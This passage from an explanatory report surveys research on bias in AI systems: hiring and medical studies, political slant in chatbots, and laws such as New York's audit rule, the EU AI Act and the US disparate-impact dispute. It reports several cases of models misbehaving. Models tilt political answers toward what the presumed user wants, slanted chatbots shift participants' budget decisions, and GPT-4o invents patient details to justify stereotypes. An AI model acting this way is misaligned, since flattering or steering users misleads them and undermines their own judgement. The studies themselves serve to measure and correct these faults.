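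However, the untrained versions hardly responded to anything in the CVs, and much of the amplification came from models becoming able to do the task at all. Training raised the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to that weight, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10% to 50%, while the penalty for disabled candidates shrank by at least a quarter. The training also covered far more than safety, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change safety training caused.

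Disabled people seem to benefit least. In the training data of Olmo 3, the one family of models whose data were fully open, the safety examples mentioned disability nearly as often as gender or race. But examples arguing for disabled people's equality were 34% rarer than those arguing for gender equality and 40% rarer than those arguing for racial equality. This is a plausible reason for the penalty, though the researchers did not test it by retraining a model with more such examples.

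Telling a model to be fair is an easier remedy but has had mixed results. In the Bocconi study, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the CVs they wrote less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

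Kondapally and colleagues instead retrained models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard English version had received. This reduced the gap for several traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side.

### From word associations to decisions

Hidden associations matter mainly if they affect what happens to people. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested this link in medicine with ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models. They gave each model a list of words and told it to assign every word to one of two groups, such as white or Black patients. The score was

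$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{positive words given to group A}}{\text{all positive words}}+\frac{\text{negative words given to group B}}{\text{all negative words}}-1$$

where group A is the one that stereotypes favour. If a model gives white patients four of five positive words and Black patients four of five negative ones, its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. That is close to the average of 0.61 for race. GPT-4o scored 0.997 when the words described whether patients followed medical advice, which means that it almost always paired Black patients with words such as "non-compliant".

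These scores show a consistent stereotype, but the test exaggerates how strongly a model would act on it. The models could not answer "neither", which is the right answer when nothing is known about the patients, so even a slight preference produces the maximum score if a model repeats it every time.

In a second test, the models wrote short profiles of two patients and then decided which one was "adherent" and which "resistant". Across all subjects, 66% of decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% by chance. The models based these decisions on details they had invented. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that a Black patient had "expressed distrust" and then used this to call him resistant. This is worrying in a program that summarises medical notes, but the test did not involve decisions about treatment.

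The link between the two tests was weak and sometimes absent. Social class had one of the highest association scores, 0.56, but the lowest decision score, 0.12 on a scale where 0 is unbiased. Religion had a low association score, 0.18, and the highest decision score, 0.40. On health insurance, GPT-4o had the maximum association score, yet its decisions slightly favoured the group that the stereotype disadvantages. A hospital that used word associations to find the topics with the most biased decisions would have picked the wrong ones.

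Jia and colleagues found that stronger associations predicted lower odds of discriminatory decisions, although they conclude the opposite. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055, so a one-point rise in the association score went with a fall of about 94% in the odds of a stereotyped decision. The researchers suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training while subtle bias does not. That is possible, but a variable coded the wrong way round would produce the same numbers.

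They also changed the patients' identities in real hospital case reports and found what they call a 90% bias rate in GPT-4o's recommendations. The triage experiments showed that such a rate means little unless we know how often the answers change when the same case is repeated.

It is equally unclear how reasoning before answering affects bias. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average association score of 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model, but it sometimes used its reasoning to justify a stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91%, but only in some settings.

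Researchers still mostly haven't tested whether the laboratory results hold in real hiring. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the Bocconi experiments did not follow real applicants or measure lost wages. An employer may give the model different instructions from those in the experiments, combine its score with other information or let a recruiter overrule it. Researchers could learn more by taking an employer's past applications, changing only the names or dialect, and running them through the exact system the employer uses.

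Tests of salary advice require less inference about real-world harm, because researchers measure the answer a user would receive. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request cannot see the figure it would have given a man. If she follows advice that is $79 a month too low and the employer agrees, she loses $948 in the first year.

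## Political slant in chatbots

About one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey that the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*. Most tests find that chatbots lean left by American standards. But the size of the lean depends on how testers ask their questions, and its direction can reverse when the user claims to be a conservative.

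### Political questionnaires

Many researchers give chatbots questionnaires written for people. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) describes a popular one, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

Forced choices like these can make a slight preference look strong, as in the word-association tests about patients. A model that leans only 52% to 48% towards the left-wing answer on each of 20 statements will give that answer all 20 times if its settings make it always choose the likelier one. Outside a questionnaire, the same model might decline to take sides. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues found in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) that models often avoid ideological questions, which casts doubt on earlier claims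 about their bias.

Forced-choice questions can also make a model look politically balanced when it is only responding to the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option will give each answer equally often if the testers swap the order half the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used a better yardstick. They gave six models 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, which show how Democrats and Republicans answered. For a question with $K$ answers in order, the distance between a model $M$ and a party $P$ is

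$$d(M,P)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_M(k)-F_P(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of responses that fall among the first $k$ answers. In an invented example, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of Democrats choose the four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Republicans are the mirror image. A model that always answers "agree" is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.45 from the Republicans, so it is closer to the Democrats on this question.

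All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the share was 75% to 82%. The models also leaned left on the Political Compass Test and a third questionnaire.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it handles other tasks. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles, and the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A left-leaning model that simply treated its own views as the centre should have labelled them as right-leaning instead. The models also recognised only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content.

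### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the 500 most partisan questions and changed only what the user claimed to be. Some prompts began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| What the user claimed to be | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
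| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to give users the answers they seem to want. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that it affects ordinary tests of political slant, because a bare list of survey questions suggests that a researcher is asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely user, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer this user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Part of the measured lean may therefore come from models adapting their answers to a presumed left-wing tester. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that such replies do not necessarily show what caused a model's original answers.

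Their prompt was ambiguous, since a model could read it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. But the pattern also appeared, more weakly, when the user claimed to work for a progressive or conservative think tank, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of it. They calculate that the models moved eight times as far to the right for conservatives as to the left for progressives. That ratio is partly due to the models already agreeing with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions, which left them less room to move left.

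These results suggest that the left-wing lean most affects users who reveal nothing about their politics. Conservatives who mention their politics may face the opposite problem, a chatbot that agrees with them too readily.

### What readers notice

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer used human readers instead of questionnaires. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025).

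For 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did so for seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated its answer as left-leaning. They saw a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments for both sides, as neutral. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and better.

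The obvious weakness of this method, as Hall acknowledges, is that readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. That matters less for the death penalty, where people mostly disagree about values, than it would for climate change. Democrats also perceived a left-wing slant, so the result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. The researchers told Fox Business that they were measuring how users perceive the models' default answers, not the companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

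### The developers' own tests

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health-care policy and a case for the Republicans'. A language model then checks whether the two responses are equally helpful. A chatbot that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

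| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 9% |

The differences between the top four are too small to matter. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic tested it without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) but gave Claude, Grok and Llama theirs. But Gemini was also tested without one and got the best score.

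OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, describes a different test. The test covers 100 topics, with questions on each worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

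OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

Hall objects that both companies used their own models as graders, which he compares to letting students mark their own exams. He also found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The companies also had a commercial reason to look neutral, since the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" at the time, as Fortune (2025) noted.

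Anthropic has a partial reply, since it published its prompts and grading instructions and also tried GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But graders that agree can still be wrong, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The graders also had different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed even though one response sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked.

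Grok's results show how much measurements of political slant depend on the method. Grok's score was nearly perfect in Anthropic's test, but when Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey with models available in late summer 2025, readers rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Anthropic mainly tested whether a model would help either side equally well, while Hall's readers judged what it said in response to a neutral question. A model can help both sides equally well and still favor one in its own answers.

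### Other languages, governments and owners

A chatbot's views can change with the language of the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test of eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 18 dilemmas about values in Korean and English. The probability of choosing a given option shifted by about 20 percentage points on average between the two languages, and each model switched sides on two to six of the dilemmas. Not every dilemma about values is political, but a questionnaire given only in English doesn't establish how a model will answer in Korean.

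Left and right also mean different things in different countries. Universal public health insurance divides American parties but not British ones. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on American politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) avoids an American scale by having models vote on real parliamentary motions and comparing their votes with each party's.

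The readers who found DeepSeek's models neutral were judging answers about American controversies, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. A model can be balanced on these and still avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. A test for state influence would need to include those subjects, preferably in Chinese as well as English.

An owner's influence is easier to see in Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Hall recounts that Musk promised to make it politically neutral, but hasty changes led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and express a range of extreme views. Readers still rated its ordinary policy answers as left-leaning, so an owner can evidently change a chatbot's politics without getting the result he intended.

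### Where the slant comes from

A model can pick up a political slant at several stages. Its training text contains some political views more often than others. Human raters then reward the answers they prefer, and Törnberg and Schimmel note that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This probably makes models sycophantic, and if most raters share the same politics, it could also shift the models' default answers toward those politics.

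Developers also add values deliberately. Since early 2024, for example, Anthropic has trained models to discuss politics without taking sides and to respect traditional values as well as progressive ones. After training, filters can block certain answers, and a system prompt can change the tone of the rest. The system prompt is the easiest part to change. The readers preferred answers from models told to be neutral, which suggests that changing the prompt can work.

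Working out how much each stage contributes is much harder. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download. But the two kinds differ in their data, training and instructions, so this comparison can't identify the cause. A developer could find out by testing the same model after each stage.

### Gemini's historical pictures

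In February 2024, users found that Gemini was generating historically inaccurate pictures of German soldiers and nineteenth-century American senators. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while working on a fix.

Image generators tend to show too many white people, and the attempt to make images more diverse was meant to correct this. Varying the race and sex of the people depicted works well for "a doctor", because a doctor can be anyone, but it produces false images for "a US senator in the 1800s", because the request already limits who the person could have been. A better rule would vary race and sex only where the request leaves them open. Amsterdam's correction to its welfare model backfired in a similar way.

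The incident became evidence in a political argument. President Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), objects that a major AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders because its training put diversity above accuracy. The order does not name Gemini, but the description fits. Developers can also make this mistake without intending to sacrifice accuracy, if they forget that some requests are about the past.

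The order also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but agreed to do so for other races. This second example involves unequal treatment rather than historical inaccuracy, and a paired test would detect it.

### Do slanted chatbots change people's politics?

Politically biased chatbots influenced people's political decisions in an experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024). *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* describes how they recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions. Participants did not know that theirs might be biased.

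In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot and gave their opinion again. Each person discussed one topic that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. The conservative topics were covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage, and a unilateral foreign policy. The liberal topics were multifamily housing and a wildlife law from 1900.

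This table converts the published results into odds ratios. A figure above 1 means participants were more likely to move to the right than people who used the neutral chatbot, and a figure below 1 means they were more likely to move to the left.

| Participants | Chatbot | Conservative topics | Liberal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | 0.43 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Democrats | Conservative | 2.66 | 4.22 |
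| Republicans | Liberal | 0.45 | 1.22 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Conservative | 1.21 (not significant) | 4.14 |

Some of the effects were missing because Republicans already supported the conservative topics, so a conservative chatbot could not move them much further. Others were missing because even the neutral chatbot moved people of both parties to the left on the liberal topics, so the liberal one could add little.

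In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to a conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4. Both groups moved about a twelfth of the budget after typically sending the chatbot five messages.

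The chatbots emphasised different things, with the conservative one talking more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. Their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different.

Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI seemed somewhat less susceptible to the chatbots' slant. The evidence is thin, because the only clearly significant result was for Democrats on the conservative topics, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but it influenced them about as much as the others. The largest changes to the budget occurred when the chatbot's slant was opposed to the participant's politics, so the results do not support Fisher and colleagues' claim that chatbots had an even stronger effect on people who already shared their slant.

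Ordinary chatbots probably sway people less than the ones in the experiment did, because the researchers told the slanted versions which side to take and chose topics on which few people had firm opinions. They also measured the effect immediately, so they could not tell whether it lasted.

Experiments like this cannot show whether chatbots have changed how anyone votes. Fisher and colleagues point to research estimating that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Cable companies introduced the channel in some towns before others, so researchers could compare towns with and without it. Chatbots became available almost everywhere at once, which makes their effect harder to isolate. They also adapt to the user, so in everyday life they may reinforce people's opinions more often than they change them.

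### Three ideas of neutrality

For Anthropic, neutrality largely means treating both sides equally. This suits disputes about values, and a paired test can measure it. But it fails when one side is mistaken. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that this was up to each person to decide. Equal treatment can also make a chatbot too cautious. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and many people think the rule led them to avoid those issues.

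Another view is that a chatbot should follow the evidence, even if one party dislikes the result. This approach would have settled the question about Hitler, but it is less useful for abortion or the death penalty, where people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do. The company also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and people who distrust the company will distrust its decision.

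The third option is to let users choose a chatbot with the politics they like. No company would then impose its values on everyone, but people might hear only what they already believe. Demand may be lower than expected, because Democrats, Republicans and independents in Hall's survey all rated unslanted answers highest for quality.

Hall's own proposal, which combines the first two, is that a chatbot should present the main perspectives when a question turns on values or the evidence is mixed, and give a straight answer when the evidence is overwhelming. Anthropic's written aims for Claude are similar. It is difficult to decide which kind of question is being asked, and many political questions are both. For instance, the minimum wage debate involves the factual question of whether a higher minimum reduces employment and the value judgment of whether the increase is worth some lost jobs.

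### The order on "woke AI"

Trump's order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the vendor must pay to remove the model.

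The order's own neutrality is open to question. The only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately described experiments in which employers called back fewer Black applicants might come close to invoking one of these concepts, so the two principles could conflict. Hall adds that the administration has not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid censorship.

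The order's defenders can reply that it covers only what the government buys, and that a customer may choose its products. Vendors can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions they give their models and their test results. But developers often sell the same model to everyone, so a large customer's demands could affect the version the public uses.

The official guidance is milder than the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by White House budget director Vought (2025), repeats the ban on "ideological dogmas" but omits "such as DEI". Agencies must ask for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for more, including the results of paired tests and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The guidance sets no limit on how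 slanted a model may be.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version dropped most mentions of those principles and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately. However, the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, which gives it a good deal of discretion.

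The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The next day, the Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers, with template contracts that keep the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance described compliance as mandatory. A company that sells the same chatbot to both the Pentagon and a civilian agency may therefore have to meet two different descriptions of neutrality. Vought's guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

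## How the evidence has shaped law and policy priorities

Few laws respond directly to a particular study of AI bias. The closest links are in court decisions. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS scores in sentencing, but required a written warning that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads the warning still doesn't know how large the bias is or how to correct for it.

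A wrongful arrest in Detroit led to limits on how police there use face recognition. In 2020, they arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone or put anyone in a photo line-up based on a match alone. The line-up rule reduces the risk that a witness will repeat the software's mistake.

In Britain, the main legal tool is a duty in the Equality Act 2010, which predates most of these systems. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached this duty because it never tried to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had shown that the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but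 the court held that this did not excuse the force from checking.

This makes the organisation with access to the system responsible for investigating it, rather than the people it scans. But the duty only requires the organisation to consider discrimination properly; it does not have to choose the least discriminatory option. In 2024, the duty did not prevent police chiefs from returning the threshold for searches of the national database to a more biased setting a month after they had raised it.

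### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, was the first major law to require bias audits of hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case. The law also doesn't set a passing mark or require employers to act on a bad result.

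The calculation can also hide a disparity. If a tool gives scores rather than recommendations, the city's rules compare the shares of each group that score above the median. Employers with many applicants usually want only the best few. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and group A's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
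|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median, as in the audit | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| Score in the top 10% of all applicants | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |

The audit would report a ratio above four-fifths, while an employer that interviewed the top tenth would be well below it.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely determine the decision. An employer can decide that its software is exempt because its recruiters have enough say, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgment.

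The city also did little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible department received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Complaints are a poor way to enforce New York's audit law because applicants rarely know which software scored them, let alone how it scored other people. Experience with the law is therefore strong evidence that an audit law needs a clear scope and an agency that looks for violations itself. It is only weak evidence against audits in general.

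### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires developers to manage the risks, examine their data for bias and allow human oversight. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes, as well as decisions about public benefits. The original Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Under such a rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to examine its use of nationality in advance.

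Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have faced heavy costs without knowing exactly how to comply. That is a reasonable argument for a delay, but the delay leaves people without the protections for another 16 months.

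A developer that has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring vendor therefore has an incentive to launch its product before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. The 2024 Act made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

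The 2026 amendment also addresses an obstacle to measuring bias. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, but comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to which. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI.

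The amendment sets strict conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for such limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. These limits reduce the risk that records of people's ethnicity will leak or that someone will use them for another purpose, as Dutch officials did with nationality records. But the ban on sharing could make it harder for outside researchers to check an organisation's results. For systems outside the high-risk category, the amendment permits bias checks but does not require them.

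### Colorado and other American states

Colorado acted early, passing a 2021 insurance law that addresses unfair discrimination resulting from big data and predictive algorithms. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing firm, listed the law among lawmakers' responses to evidence of algorithmic harm.

In 2024, Colorado went further with a law on AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other services. It would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Companies would also have had to assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. Businesses objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". The legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it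 in May 2026, before it took effect.

The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to start on 1 January 2027. It dropped the yearly assessments and the general duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology plays a material part in an important decision. After an unfavourable decision, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. These rights would help someone whom a system confused with another person. They would do less for a Black applicant rejected by a hiring model that applied its own rules correctly, because a racial disparity is visible only in the results of many applicants.

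States disagree about whether unequal results alone should make the use of AI illegal. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating. A Texas law that took effect on the same day forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the same hiring software unintentionally rejected Black applicants more often in both states, without a good business reason, the employer might have broken the Illinois law but probably not the Texas one.

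### The dispute over disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Federal agencies now give low priority to enforcing this liability. In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups.

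Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs against Workday are doing. But the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints closed its remaining disparate impact cases in September 2025, which left people to pursue their claims without its help. Losing that help is serious when a vendor holds the evidence and an investigation requires statisticians.

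The change goes further outside employment. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its rules for organisations it funds, including many police departments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such provisions, so only the government could enforce them. Anyone challenging a police force's crime forecasts under federal civil rights law now generally has to prove intentional discrimination.

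Critics argue that the doctrine pushes employers towards quotas. If a company selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 76 of 200 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76. The company may have a good reason for its test, but proving this in court could cost more than the jobs are worth. Selecting four more Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.80. The easiest way to do that is to choose four people because of their race, which is illegal.

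In 2004, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), holding that an employer may discard a test to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has strong evidence that it would lose such a case.

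The case for the doctrine is that much of the bias in AI involves neither intent nor any mention of race. Neither the hospital software nor the hiring games used race as an input. Researchers found the problem in both cases by comparing groups, and their findings would provide no basis for action under a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination. Such a law could also reward companies for not testing their software, since a company that found a disparity and kept using the software would create evidence against itself.

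Defenders add that disparate-impact doctrine does not require equal results. An employer may keep a test that serves a real business need, unless an equally good alternative would be less discriminatory. With software, such an alternative is often easy to find. In the hospital study, changing the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients without setting a racial target.

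The quota argument is strongest when employers treat the four-fifths rule as a target and adjust results to meet it, and much weaker when testing leads a company to fix a bad label or drop an irrelevant question. Building racial targets into a model during training falls in between, and courts have barely considered it. A law could address both concerns by protecting companies that look for less discriminatory models while forbidding them to change individual results because of race.

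### Six policies from one finding

People who accept the same evidence of bias can want opposite policies. Marta Ziosi and Dasha Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, studied reactions to a crime prediction algorithm for Chicago. The algorithm's creators had also used it to study the police, and reported that rising crime led to more arrests in wealthier areas while poorer areas lost out on police resources.

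Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people from community organisations, universities and the public sector. They identified six ways in which people used the algorithm's bias as evidence:

- to reform how police allocate patrols
- to reject policing by algorithm altogether
- to argue that crime is a structural problem rather than a matter of individual behaviour
- to collect data on people in authority, such as the police themselves
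- to support efforts to repair and heal families and communities
- to reaffirm existing authority, in the case of some powerful groups.

People who want better patrols might ask for a corrected algorithm, while people who think the neighbourhood needs jobs and counselling instead of police would see that correction as prolonging a bad policy. More accurate measurement would not settle their disagreement, because they want different things from the police.

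Eighteen interviews cannot show how common each view is, and people might agree more about a system with a less contested purpose. Almost everyone wants a hospital to find its sickest patients, so evidence that a system was missing them pointed fairly clearly to a new label. Ziosi and Pruss recommend giving more weight to the communities most affected by imprisonment. This would bring in knowledge that officials lack. But those communities also disagree among themselves, and victims of crime may want more patrols.

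### Transport and emergency services

The rules for vehicles barely address the problem researchers found. In the EU, most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars because they belong to a group of products with their own safety laws. Under the 2026 amendment, those laws are expected to incorporate similar requirements "in due course". The EU's 2022 rules for automated driving forbid systems from weighing people's lives by personal characteristics when a collision is unavoidable. But failing to detect a child does not involve weighing lives, so a car could comply with that rule and still be more dangerous to children.

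A 2024 US braking standard includes a test in which a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars and the car must brake in time. The test takes place in daylight, although detectors miss more people of all ages at night. Regulators could extend it, without any new theory of fairness, by requiring the same performance for children and adults in the dark.

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, gives couriers and drivers more specific rights. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand reasons and a review. Platforms may compare a selfie with the worker's own stored photograph, but may not identify workers by searching a database of faces. Pa Edrissa Manjang could not have relied on these rights against Uber Eats because he worked in Britain. They might have got him a proper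 answer sooner, although it may have been human reviewers who misjudged his photograph.

The AI Act's high-risk list also includes systems that prioritise emergency calls, dispatch police or medics, or triage emergency patients, and the duties for these systems start in December 2027 as well. In the United States, the federal rule on decision tools in health care can apply to a hospital's triage software, but there appears to be no comparable federal rule for police or ambulance dispatch software. For emergency services, lawmakers have acted before anyone has documented harm from a deployed system. That seems sensible, because a caller who gets the wrong response may have no chance to appeal.

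### Where bias ranks among AI risks

Governments have limited money and staff, so how much they do about bias depends partly on its importance relative to other AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

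If no new precautions were taken, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Discrimination was not among these five, nor was it in the top five when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most. The experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%.

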